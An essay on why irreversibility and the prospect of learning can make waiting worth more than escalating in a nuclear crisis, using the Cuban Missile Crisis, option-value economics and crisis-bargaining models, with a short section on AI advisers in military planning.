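# Irreversibility, model uncertainty and the option value of not escalating

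## What does it mean to keep options open in a nuclear crisis?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between states in which at least one side could use nuclear weapons and neither can be sure what the other will do. The planner is the human or AI that chooses a side's next step. Planners are often advised to avoid steps they cannot take back. A planner that holds fire today can still strike tomorrow, when it may know more, but it cannot undo a strike, whatever it learns afterwards.

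The advice to keep options open rests on three things the planner does not know: the adversary's resolve (how much loss and risk it will bear rather than give way), its retaliation capacity (the force it could still use after an attack), and the accuracy of the planner's own world model (the planner's beliefs about how its actions lead to outcomes).

All three were in doubt in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba and President John F. Kennedy and his advisers secretly debated for several days how to respond. American intelligence had judged in September that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not take such a risk. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a White House recording transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow, shows Kennedy admitting the error. A planner that has misread an adversary's resolve once has reason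 to test it next time with a step that can be reversed. The adversary's response to a demand or a blockade is evidence the planner can use in deciding whether to attack, whereas the response to an air strike is evidence that comes after that decision.

The capacity to retaliate was just as uncertain. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, warned on 20 October that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and that mobile launchers could fire the rest, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Nobody at the meeting knew for certain whether nuclear warheads had reached the island. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought that photographs taken during a blockade might show that there were none. This uncertainty seems to have mattered a great deal. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning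 of key members of Kennedy's crisis committee and finds that the feasibility of atomic retaliation was a crucial predictor of American choices.

On 16 October, McNamara asked what kind of world would exist after the first 50 to 100 sorties and how the United States would stop at that point, and said he did not know. American officials' world model also had a gap they were unaware of. They learned only later that Soviet forces were prepared to answer an invasion of Cuba with tactical nuclear weapons, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. Choosing a reversible step leaves the planner room to act when such a fault is discovered, though it does not correct the model itself.

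### The basic terms

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and can range from threats to nuclear use. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, counts an increase as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, so one side can take a step it considers routine and discover that its adversary considers it an attack on something vital. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) see some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages because the two sides do not yet understand each other's red lines.

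An irreversible step is an action whose main effects the planner cannot later undo without unacceptable sacrifice. The definition needs the words "main" and "unacceptable" because a term that covered every loss would not help in choosing between them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs one way. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of clearing a primary forest, after which a secondary forest can still grow on the same land. The new forest may look much like the old one but will have a different ecology.

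Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. Quasi-option value is the part of it that comes from expecting to learn something before deciding. It needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning, all at once. If delay will not reduce the planner's ignorance, there is no quasi-option value in delay, and a planner that will know no more on Friday than on Monday needs some other reason to wait until Friday. How much the prospect of learning is worth depends on the probabilities and the stakes, and it can be too little to justify waiting. (Environmental economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's aversion to risk. It plays no part in the argument about crises.)

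Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the planner cannot settle on one set of probabilities. For example, a commander may be unable to say whether the chance of a nuclear reply is 2 percent or 20 percent. Calibration is the match between a planner's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated planner says it is 90 percent sure, it is right about nine times in ten.

### Deaths, commitments and secrets

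Steps in a crisis can be irreversible physically, politically or in the information they give away, and a step that is harmless in one respect may be final in another.

Physical irreversibility covers deaths and destroyed forces. McNamara expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planned air strike of 800 sorties to kill several thousand Russians. The strike's gains would have been less permanent. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, asked what would stop the Soviets from building the sites again six months later, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Nothing permanent about it." The president was more hopeful four days later, when he summed up the intelligence as showing that a missile capability, once destroyed, would be difficult to restore. If Taylor was right, the strike would have done permanent harm for a temporary gain.

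Political irreversibility comes from staked prestige and public commitments. In September 1962, Kennedy said that the United States would not allow offensive missiles in Cuba. In October he remarked that he should have said he did not care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would now increase the risks. His statement at a press conference had made inaction much harder to choose before any fighting began.

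Revealing a capability or an intention is also irreversible, because the adversary cannot unlearn it. The harm is easy to overlook because nothing is visibly damaged. Announcing the discovery of the missiles would have won the United States considerable political support, but Kennedy saw that he would also lose the advantages of a strike, since Moscow would guess what was coming. Taylor expected the Soviets to hide the missiles under the trees almost at once.

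### Up the ladder

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses an updated version with 30. Five rungs are enough to show how escalation becomes harder to reverse higher up the ladder.

A protest does no physical harm, and a government can let the matter drop more easily if it protested in private. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of Kennedy's coercive diplomacy, observes that any public demand for removal of the missiles would inevitably put Khrushchev's prestige at stake. Even a private message gives the other side warning. State Department officials proposed a note that allowed Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, 24 hours to respond, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk himself acknowledged that Castro might use the time to bring up anti-aircraft weapons around the missiles.

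An *alert* puts forces on higher readiness. Most of it is reversible, since bombers can land and crews can stand down, but the adversary will have noticed and may have raised its own readiness in response. McNamara thought that any attack on Cuba would probably require an alert of the American nuclear bomber force, and he warned that alerts carried risks of their own. Quiet preparation had fewer drawbacks. He told Kennedy that the president could put off the decision to strike until 24 hours beforehand, and for now had only to decide whether he wanted the air force to be ready. This is a nearly pure case of option value, because a modest effort now preserves a choice for later. The need for secrecy limited this approach. About 400 pilots would have to be briefed, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, immediately asked whether that was secure.

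A navy can lift a blockade it has imposed. Kennedy offered to do so on 27 October if the missiles were removed, in a letter described in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). He called the measure a "quarantine" because a blockade was an act of war under international law. Meanwhile, he had the Pentagon draw up plans for an air strike. Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision* describes this as hedging his bets. His reason for the blockade, recorded in the minutes of 20 October, comes close to a definition of quasi-option value. If it began on Sunday, the United States would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and would be "in a better position to know what move to make next."

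A blockade is reversible only as long as nobody runs it or fires on it, because sinking a ship cannot be undone. Robert Kennedy had foreseen on the first day of the crisis that a blockade might mean sinking Soviet ships and submarines. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, welcomed steps to keep the two sides' vessels apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences." While the ships wait, both sides can also come to see backing down as a greater loss of prestige.

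A planner can halt a *conventional strike* after the first wave, but by then people have died and surprise is lost. Halting may also be harder than the plan suggests. McNamara thought it highly probable that an air strike would lead to an invasion, and feared that the United States would lose control of events. The Joint Chiefs preferred no military action to a strike limited to the missiles, because a limited strike would leave Cuban and Soviet aircraft free to hit back. A strike would also have removed some of Kennedy's own options. He worried that if he attacked Cuba, Khrushchev would have a clear line to take West Berlin, which, in the words that TIME quotes, "leaves me only one alternative, which is to fire nuclear weapons."

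*Nuclear use* is the least reversible step. A state that has fired one weapon can still choose not to fire a second, but it cannot undo the deaths or the precedent. It would have broken a taboo on first use that, as Payne (2026) notes in *Shall we play a game?*, has held since 1945.

Reversibility also depends on the other side. *Dangerous Thresholds* concludes that escalation can rarely, if ever, be controlled in the normal sense of the word, because any party to a conflict can escalate further. Even if Kennedy recalled his ships, he could not undo whatever Khrushchev had done in response.

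Inaction can also be irreversible when the planner faces a closing window, in which waiting removes options or worsens the planner's position. Taylor argued on 20 October that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. In a model of investors rather than states, Mason and Weeds (2003) found that competition to move first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it.

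### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of two literatures that developed largely apart. The economic literature concerns investment and conservation. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced quasi-option value in 1974 for problems such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves a forest can still develop it later, but it cannot restore the original forest after clearing it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in 1994. A firm that buys equipment it cannot resell gives up the chance to wait for more information, and should count that loss as part of the cost of investing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examined how the two ideas relate, and according to the OECD chapter, later formal work showed that they are distinct but connected.

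Sunstein applied the idea to law. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he advises that when regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this policy as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

The theory of nuclear crises adds an adversary and bargaining to the problem. Robert Jervis showed how leaders misperceive one another's intentions and become increasingly hostile as a result, which is a reason to distrust one's first reading of a crisis. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the premise that war is costly and risky, so rational states should have reason to look for a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A planner that has not yet attacked can still reach that settlement. Thomas Schelling's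 work on commitment is harder to reconcile with the economists' advice. He argued that the credibility of a threat depends partly on a side's ability to constrain its own future options, which a planner cannot do while keeping them all open.

The economist John Quiggin's blog post *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) combines the two lines of thought in an argument about preventive war, written with Iraq in mind. Quiggin argues that the alternative to attacking is usually to wait a few months, and that the results of waiting are easy to describe. The threat grows or fades, and at worst one fights later on poorer terms. The results of a war are far harder to foresee. Formal estimates leave out surprises, most of which are unpleasant, so the estimates are too optimistic, especially when the problem is poorly understood. A reader commented that a state that has not started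 a war can easily do so later, but cannot undo the decision once it has.

Another reader objected that the argument depends on which option is considered more uncertain, since the Bush administration had thought it was leaving Saddam Hussein alone. The objection has some weight, because Quiggin's asymmetry is a claim about how well people can foresee the effects of waiting compared with the effects of war, and it may hold for most wars but fail for a particular crisis. Yakov Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, makes the more general point that a planner may reasonably choose the option with the worse estimated outcome when the estimates for the other option are much less certain. The planner must still judge in each case which option is more uncertain.

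### Why the question now concerns AI

No government is known to have given an AI system the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of that decision. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that bringing AI into nuclear operations is for now a lower priority at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and it used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran.

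Governments are turning to AI for advice. Payne writes that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries around the world are already exploring how AI might support human judgment in a crisis, which is one reason researchers have begun to put language models in charge of simulated crises. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, American commanders are to get software agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options within seconds, while humans make every decision. The department wants these agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

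Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, thinks models that run through many scenarios could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it. In his view, the greatest strategic catastrophes come more from overconfidence in simple models of war than from irrationality. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are more worried. They argue that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, displaces a commander's judgment. If commanders defer in this way, an AI adviser that undervalued waiting could sway a decision it had no authority to make, by how it ranked the options or by leaving out the option to wait.

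## When is waiting worth more than acting?

Waiting is worth more than acting when the planner expects to learn something that could change its decision, and when the mistakes this would prevent would do more harm than the delay. Economists first proved a version of this claim for a government deciding whether to build on a wilderness when it expects to learn later how much the wilderness is worth.

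Planners who replace an unknown value with its average, then pick whichever option comes out ahead, make irreversible decisions too often. Henry proved this in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), examining a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Arrow and Fisher similarly found in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the damaging activity. The case for waiting does not depend on risk aversion, because the result holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average outcomes.

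Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, gives a short proof that the prospect of learning can turn a decision to build into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop land that may turn out to be worth a lot or a little if preserved, and the value of developing it lies somewhere in between. If the government will learn nothing, preserving the land for good is worth the average of the high and low values. If it will learn the true value, it can keep the land when that value is high and build when it is low, so the value of building replaces the low value in the average. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting but not the value of building today, because a government that has already built can't act on what it learns.

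People seem to follow this logic in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information initially choose a less irreversible position. This is some evidence that the effect is intuitive, though laboratory subjects are not under the pressure of a crisis.

### The strike example

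A hypothetical planner is considering a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before it can use them. In arbitrary units, the planner gains 10 if the strike succeeds, loses 100 if enough of the adversary's forces survive to retaliate, and gets 0 by never striking. The planner puts the chance of success, p, at 0.92. If anything, assuming a loss only ten times the gain favors the strike.

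The planner can also wait for one period. Waiting lowers the planner's payoff by 0.5, perhaps because forces have to stay on alert, but at the end of the period the planner learns whether the adversary could have retaliated.

Striking now is worth, on average:

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 9.2 − 8.0 = **1.2**

This is more than 0, so a planner that compares striking with never striking will strike. A planner that waits will strike only if it learns that the strike will work. It gains 10 in 92 cases out of 100 and holds fire in the other eight:

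0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.5 = **8.7**

Waiting is worth about seven times as much as striking, even though an immediate strike would succeed more than nine times in ten. The average of 1.2 is correct, but the planner would be mistaken to leave out a third option.

Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, a longer version of Mäler's paper, define quasi-option value as the value of waiting when news will arrive minus the value of waiting when none will. Let X be the payoff of the strike, either 10 or −100, and let E stand for the average over the possibilities. Then:

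quasi-option value = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

In the first term, the planner sees X before choosing whether to strike or hold fire, so it takes the better option in each case and then averages, which gives 9.2. In the second term, it must choose before seeing X, so it averages each option first and then takes the better one, which gives 1.2. The difference is 8.0. The loss from waiting does not appear because the planner bears it with or without news. Quasi-option value can be zero but never negative, since a planner can always ignore useless news.

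The net gain from waiting is a different quantity, 8.7 − 1.2 = 7.5. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how the two are related. A planner that waits gets 8.7 more than one that never strikes. Of this, 8.0 comes from learning. The other 0.7, which Traeger calls simple option value, is the 1.2 the planner could still gain by striking next period without any news, less the 0.5 lost by waiting. Acting now is right only if it is worth more than the two values together, and here it is worth 1.2 while they total 8.7. Dixit and Pindyck, in their work on investment, use "option value" to mean the net gain, here 7.5, so two economists could report different option values for the same strike and still agree on what to do.

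A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Learning the payoff before investing always has some value. But postponing the investment also postpones the profit, so waiting is worthwhile only if the investor values a payoff next period at more than two-thirds of the same payoff today.

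Mäler and Fisher also describe how to correct a decision maker that ignores future information. It would choose correctly if it received a subsidy for waiting equal to the value of that information. In the strike example, such a planner values waiting at 0.7 and striking at 1.2, so it strikes. A subsidy of 8.0 raises the value of waiting to 8.7, so it waits instead. A rational planner should need no subsidy, but the same correction would work on a human or machine adviser that scores each option by its average outcome.

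### When the gain drops out

The example leads to a simple rule. Write c for the cost of waiting. Striking now is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), and waiting for the truth is worth 10p − c. The term 10p appears in both, because a planner that waits still collects the gain whenever the strike would have worked. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

value of waiting − value of striking now = 100(1 − p) − c

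Waiting is therefore better than striking now whenever (1 − p) × 100, the average loss from attacking an adversary that can hit back, is greater than the loss from waiting. When p is 0.92, the average loss from attacking is 8, so waiting would still be better if it caused fifteen times the loss the example assumes.

The rule does not depend on how much a successful strike would gain. If the gain were 50 instead of 10, striking now would be worth 38 and waiting 45.5, and the difference would still be 7.5. Striking today is therefore justified only if delay is harmful or failure is nearly impossible, however valuable success would be. The rule assumes that the same gain will still be available next period. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, lists the ability to delay among the conditions for any option value, and an adversary that grows more dangerous in the meantime can take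 that ability away.

| Chance of success | Striking now | Waiting | Quasi-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Wait |
| 90% | −1.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | Wait |
| 92% | 1.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | Wait |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 | Wait |
| 99% | 8.9 | 9.4 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 99.9% | 9.89 | 9.49 | 0.1 | Strike now |

Striking has a higher average value than never striking once the chance of success passes about 90.9 percent, but striking at once is the best choice only above 99.5 percent. Between those figures, a planner that relies on averages will strike when it should have waited, which is the error Henry identified. Quasi-option value is greatest near 90.9 percent, where striking and never striking have about the same average value and new information is most likely to settle the choice.

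Quasi-option value is a reason to postpone an irreversible step until the planner knows more, but not a reason to rule it out. In the example, the planner that waits still strikes 92 times in 100. At a 90 percent chance of success, a planner that expected to learn nothing would never strike, while one that expected to learn the truth would wait and then probably strike. Showing that the planner should never strike requires a further argument, for instance that the adversary will back down in the meantime, or that no later information could be good enough.

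### Learning less than the truth

Intelligence rarely reveals the whole truth. Suppose that waiting brings only a report on whether the adversary can retaliate, and that the report is right 90 percent of the time in either case. The planner strikes if the report is reassuring and holds fire if it is a warning:

0.92 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.08 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.5 = 8.28 − 0.80 − 0.5 = **6.98**

Waiting is worth 1.72 less than it was with perfect information. False alarms account for 0.92 of the loss, because they stop strikes that would have succeeded, and false reassurance accounts for the other 0.80. But waiting is still far better than striking now.

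The report is useful because it can change what the planner does. After a warning, the chance of success is still 56 percent, but a strike would lose 38 on average, so the planner holds fire. After a reassuring report, the chance rises to 99 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality would then be worthless to a planner that had to decide as soon as it arrived, because even a warning would only cancel out the first report and return the chance of success to 92 percent, and the planner would still strike.

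A report can also be too unreliable from the start to affect the decision. If it is right less than about 53.5 percent of the time, a strike is still worthwhile on average even after a warning, so the quasi-option value is zero. The report has to be right about 56.4 percent of the time before its value makes up for the 0.5 lost by waiting. Both thresholds are low because failure does much more harm than success does good, and because waiting loses little.

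Learning the truth may also take more than one period. Suppose each period of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5 and has a fixed chance r of revealing the truth. A planner that waits until it knows then has an expected payoff of 9.2 − 0.5/r, which is more than the 1.2 from striking now as long as r is above one in sixteen. So a planner could be right to wait even when it probably won't learn the truth in the next two periods, provided that its position is not getting worse.

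If the planner cannot learn anything by waiting, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking now is worth 1.2, so striking now is the better choice in this example despite the uncertainty. A planner that will never be able to count its adversary's surviving forces has reason to hold back only if it puts the loss higher than 100, puts the chance of success lower than 92 percent, or does not trust its own figure for p. The last reason involves ambiguity, which the example leaves out by treating p as known.

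Even a small quasi-option value can change the decision when the alternatives are close in value. Mäler and Fisher describe a 1996 study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, where planners had to choose between preservation, small-scale farming and permanent development for each of four plots. Preserving the forest would be worth more if it kept a viable population of elephants, and less if tourism declined. Option value was only 1.6 percent of the site's total value, but one plot was so near the margin that planners would develop it if they used averages and preserve it if they allowed for learning. Using averages would have halved the local parkland.

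### Steps that come in sizes

The irreversibility effect holds reliably when the choice is all-or-nothing. Nuclear use is close to this case, because a planner can decide how many weapons to fire but cannot partly break the taboo on first use. Most crisis decisions allow degrees. A navy can stop all ships or only those carrying weapons, and an alert can cover one base or every bomber. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner chooses from a continuous range instead of between two options.

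*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provided the standard tool for such choices. Its theorem concerns the marginal value of the first step, which is how much the planner gains or loses overall by making that step slightly larger, assuming it chooses as well as it can later. This value depends on what the planner will believe when it takes the second step. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, because the planner will end up more confident in one direction or the other. If the marginal value is a concave function of beliefs (a curve that bends downwards), spreading them out lowers its average, and the planner should take a smaller first step. If the function is convex, the planner should take a larger one, and if it is neither, the theorem does not determine which is better.

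When the first step matters later only because it limits what the planner can still choose, the function is concave and the effect holds for steps of any size. Mäler and Fisher prove this when the benefits in each period are separate and show diminishing returns. The result may not hold when the first step also changes how good or bad the later outcomes are, as it usually does in a crisis. For example, an alert on Monday limits what the planner can do on Thursday, and it may also have made the adversary angrier by then.

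In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich analysed a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage depends on total consumption, and later research gives a better idea of how toxic the good is. Escalation would resemble this if provocations accumulated and the planner learned only later how dangerous the adversary's anger was.

In their model, the prospect of learning pulls in opposite directions. A society that will know more can adjust its behaviour later, so it expects to be better off and can afford to consume more today. But its future also becomes more variable, because the news may be very good or very bad, and this is a reason to hold back. The outcome depends on the shape of the utility function v, which describes how much the society values each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how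 much it dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a risk in the future makes it prepare in advance. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

P ≥ 2A

The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if the utility function belongs to a standard family in which 1/A is linear in consumption. For one common member of that family, γ measures relative risk aversion, and the condition requires γ to be at most 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is far from certain to hold.

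In their simulations with γ at 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not undo what it had already consumed. With γ at 2, better information raised early consumption when there was no such constraint, and sometimes raised and sometimes lowered it when there was. In a crisis with this structure, a planner that strongly dislikes risk could rationally escalate further now because it expects to be better informed later.

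Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that P ≥ 2A is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for the effect. Gollier and colleagues had relied on Epstein's theorem, which identifies cases where the effect must hold but does not show that it fails elsewhere, so it may still hold for a planner whose preferences violate the condition. Narain and colleagues accepted that the effect does fail in two cases, which they considered unusual. In one, the benefits have a shape that economists rarely assume. In the other, a saver cares a great deal about having enough in every period and will not trade a bad period for a good one. Their simulations suggested that this unwillingness, rather than aversion to risk, causes the failure.

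The reply seems right about irreversible choices, and the simulations by Gollier and colleagues support it. When γ is 2 and consumption is irreversible, the condition fails, yet better information still sometimes makes society more careful. In other simulated cases it makes society less careful, so the reply does not establish that the effect holds in general. The second exception also may not be unusual in a nuclear crisis. A government cannot make up for losing its cities this week with a good settlement next month, and in that respect it is more like the anxious saver than an investor adding up profits over the years.

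Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect as a move towards the most flexible position, which need not be the one in which the planner has done least. Their example is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Buying few machines keeps more possibilities open if workers can easily replace them, but otherwise the firm does better to buy many. McNamara's advice to ready the air force before Kennedy had decided on a strike follows the same reasoning. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the planner's position becomes more flexible. A planner choosing between rungs on a ladder of escalation can ask on which of them next week's intelligence would be most useful.

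Many steps can be undone, but only at a loss, and the rule from the strike example extends to them. Suppose the planner gains 1 from a blockade if the adversary gives way, loses 20 if it keeps the blockade up against an adversary that will not, and loses 5 if it calls the blockade off. The chance that the adversary gives way is again 0.92, and the planner will learn the truth after one period whether or not it acts. Acting early now risks a loss of at most 5, from backing out. The expected loss is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 the planner would lose by waiting, so it should impose the blockade at once. If it expected to learn nothing, it should never impose the blockade, because the average result would be a loss of 0.68. The prospect of learning favours action here because the planner will know in time whether to back out. Mäler and Fisher reach a similar conclusion for graduated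 choices. When reversing each unit of a step brings a fixed loss, better information can make the best first step larger or smaller, and no general rule covers both cases.

That calculation requires the planner to know how much it would lose by backing out. In a crisis the planner often does not know this, because the loss depends partly on how the adversary has responded. Mäler and Fisher show that a planner unsure whether a step is reversible should take a smaller step than if it knew the step could be undone, and that the best step gets smaller as the chance of irreversibility rises. This result holds even if the choice is not all-or-nothing and the planner does not expect to learn anything. It therefore gives a planner partway up the escalation ladder a reason for caution even where the irreversibility effect is in doubt.

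## Does uncertainty about the adversary favour restraint?

Whether uncertainty favours restraint depends on what the planner is uncertain about. If it does not know whether the adversary could retaliate, it usually has reason not to attack, because attacking an adversary that can retaliate would be very harmful. Uncertainty about the adversary's resolve can have the opposite effect. A planner that suspects its adversary will give way may rationally demand more than it would if it knew the adversary's resolve, and so run a risk of war that better information would have removed.

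### A few surviving weapons

In the strike example, success brings a gain of 10 and retaliation a loss of 100, so each percentage point added to the chance of retaliation lowers the value of striking by 1.1. In general, if success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, striking is better than never striking only while the chance of failure is below G/(G + L), which is about 9 percent in the example. If the loss were 1,000, as it might be for a planner whose cities are within range, the limit would be about 1 percent.

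A disarming strike succeeds only if it destroys practically every weapon, which is much harder than destroying most of them. By 27 October 1962, the Soviet missile division in Cuba could fire from 24 launchers, according to its commander's report, which the National Security Archive (2013) published in English. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 24 is then:

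0.99²⁴ ≈ **0.79**

The attacker would need a 99.65 percent chance of destroying each launcher to reach the 92 percent in the example, and about 99.98 percent for an immediate strike to be better than waiting to learn the truth. McNamara had expected two-thirds at best. These figures assume that the outcomes for each launcher are independent, which is a simplification. If the outcomes all depend on whether the attack achieves surprise, the chance of destroying every launcher is higher for the same average chance per launcher, but a failure would also leave many more weapons to fire.

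The case for restraint here rests mainly on the size of the possible loss, and uncertainty about the odds strengthens it only if the planner can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the planner thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 99 percent or 85 percent, depending on how well the adversary has hidden its weapons. The average is still 92 percent, and striking now is still worth 1.2. But if the planner could learn which figure is right from one period of reconnaissance, it could strike at 99 percent, for an average gain of 8.9, and hold fire at 85 percent, where a strike would lose an average of 6.5. Waiting would then be worth half of 8.9, less the 0.5 lost by the delay, or 3.95.

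The adversary will try to make that reconnaissance fail. Fearon observes that states have an incentive to conceal their capabilities when revealing them would make the state militarily vulnerable. A government with a few missiles wants its enemy to believe that some would survive an attack, but evidence that the missiles exist may help the enemy find them. If the government hides them completely, they cannot deter an attack, because the enemy does not know they exist.

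### Demanding more and risking war

Fearon illustrates the puzzle of war with two states bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each side at least $31. War between rational governments therefore needs an explanation, and one of Fearon's is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it.

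A small change to his example shows how this leads to war. Suppose the planner can make a demand that the adversary must either accept or fight. Both sides agree that each would win half the time, and war would still cost the planner $20, but the planner does not know how much the adversary minds fighting. War would cost a resolute adversary the equivalent of $10 and an irresolute one $40. Fighting is therefore worth $40 to a resolute adversary and $10 to an irresolute one, and each will accept any settlement that leaves it at least that much. The planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the adversary is resolute.

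| Planner's demand | If the adversary is irresolute (70%) | If the adversary is resolute (30%) | Planner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Accepts: planner gets $60 | Accepts: planner gets $60 | $60 |
| $90 | Accepts: planner gets $90 | Fights: planner gets $30 | $72 |

The planner does better on average by demanding $90, although this creates a 30 percent chance of a war that both sides would rather avoid. This is Fearon's risk-return trade-off, in which a larger demand makes war more likely but leaves the planner better off if the adversary gives in. In this example, the larger demand is better on average as long as the chance of facing a resolute adversary is below 50 percent.

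Nuclear weapons make the gamble less attractive, but a planner that is confident enough of its adversary's weakness will still take it. If war would cost the planner $200, it should demand $90 only when the chance of resistance is below 12.5 percent. If war would cost $2,000, the chance must be below about 1.5 percent.

Better information would prevent this war. A planner that knew which adversary it faced would demand $90 from an irresolute one and $60 from a resolute one, for an average of $81. Knowing the adversary's type is therefore worth $9 to the planner, which is the quasi-option value of any delay that would reveal it. Fearon's theory thus supports the economists' claim that information is valuable, but it also implies that the adversary has a reason to withhold that information.

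Uncertainty about resolve still leaves a way to avoid war. In the example, an even split gives each side $50, which is more than either could expect from fighting, however resolute the adversary is. Fey and Ramsay prove this more generally in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011). Their method covers every possible bargaining procedure, so the results do not depend on who makes the first offer or how many offers follow. When states are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures never lead to war, provided the terms do not depend on what each side claims about its costs. But a planner able to dictate terms would not choose such a procedure, because it expects $72 from gambling and only $50 from splitting evenly.

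Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. A strong state will not accept what a weak one would, but if a bargaining procedure gives more to states that seem strong, weak states will pretend to be strong. Fey and Ramsay show that when war would do little enough harm to the states fighting it, every procedure that lets either side refuse a settlement carries some risk of war. An all-out nuclear war would do enormous harm, so their theorem does not imply that such a war is sometimes unavoidable. The theorem is more relevant to the limited clashes that could lead to one, because governments may expect those clashes to do little harm.

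### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, an explanation scholars call mutual optimism. In Fearon's example, if each side were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Something similar happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had far better intelligence and knew more about both armies, but states rarely reveal such knowledge because an enemy could use it to fight better.

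Fearon accepts that private information can make rational leaders disagree about who would win, but he denies that war requires such disagreement. The $90 demand can lead to war even though both sides agree on the odds. He also points out that rational leaders should distrust their own estimates when they know the other side has information they lack.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), take this last point further with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. If both play only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so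 nobody ever plays. In war, an enemy's willingness to fight is likewise a reason to think one has overestimated one's own chances.

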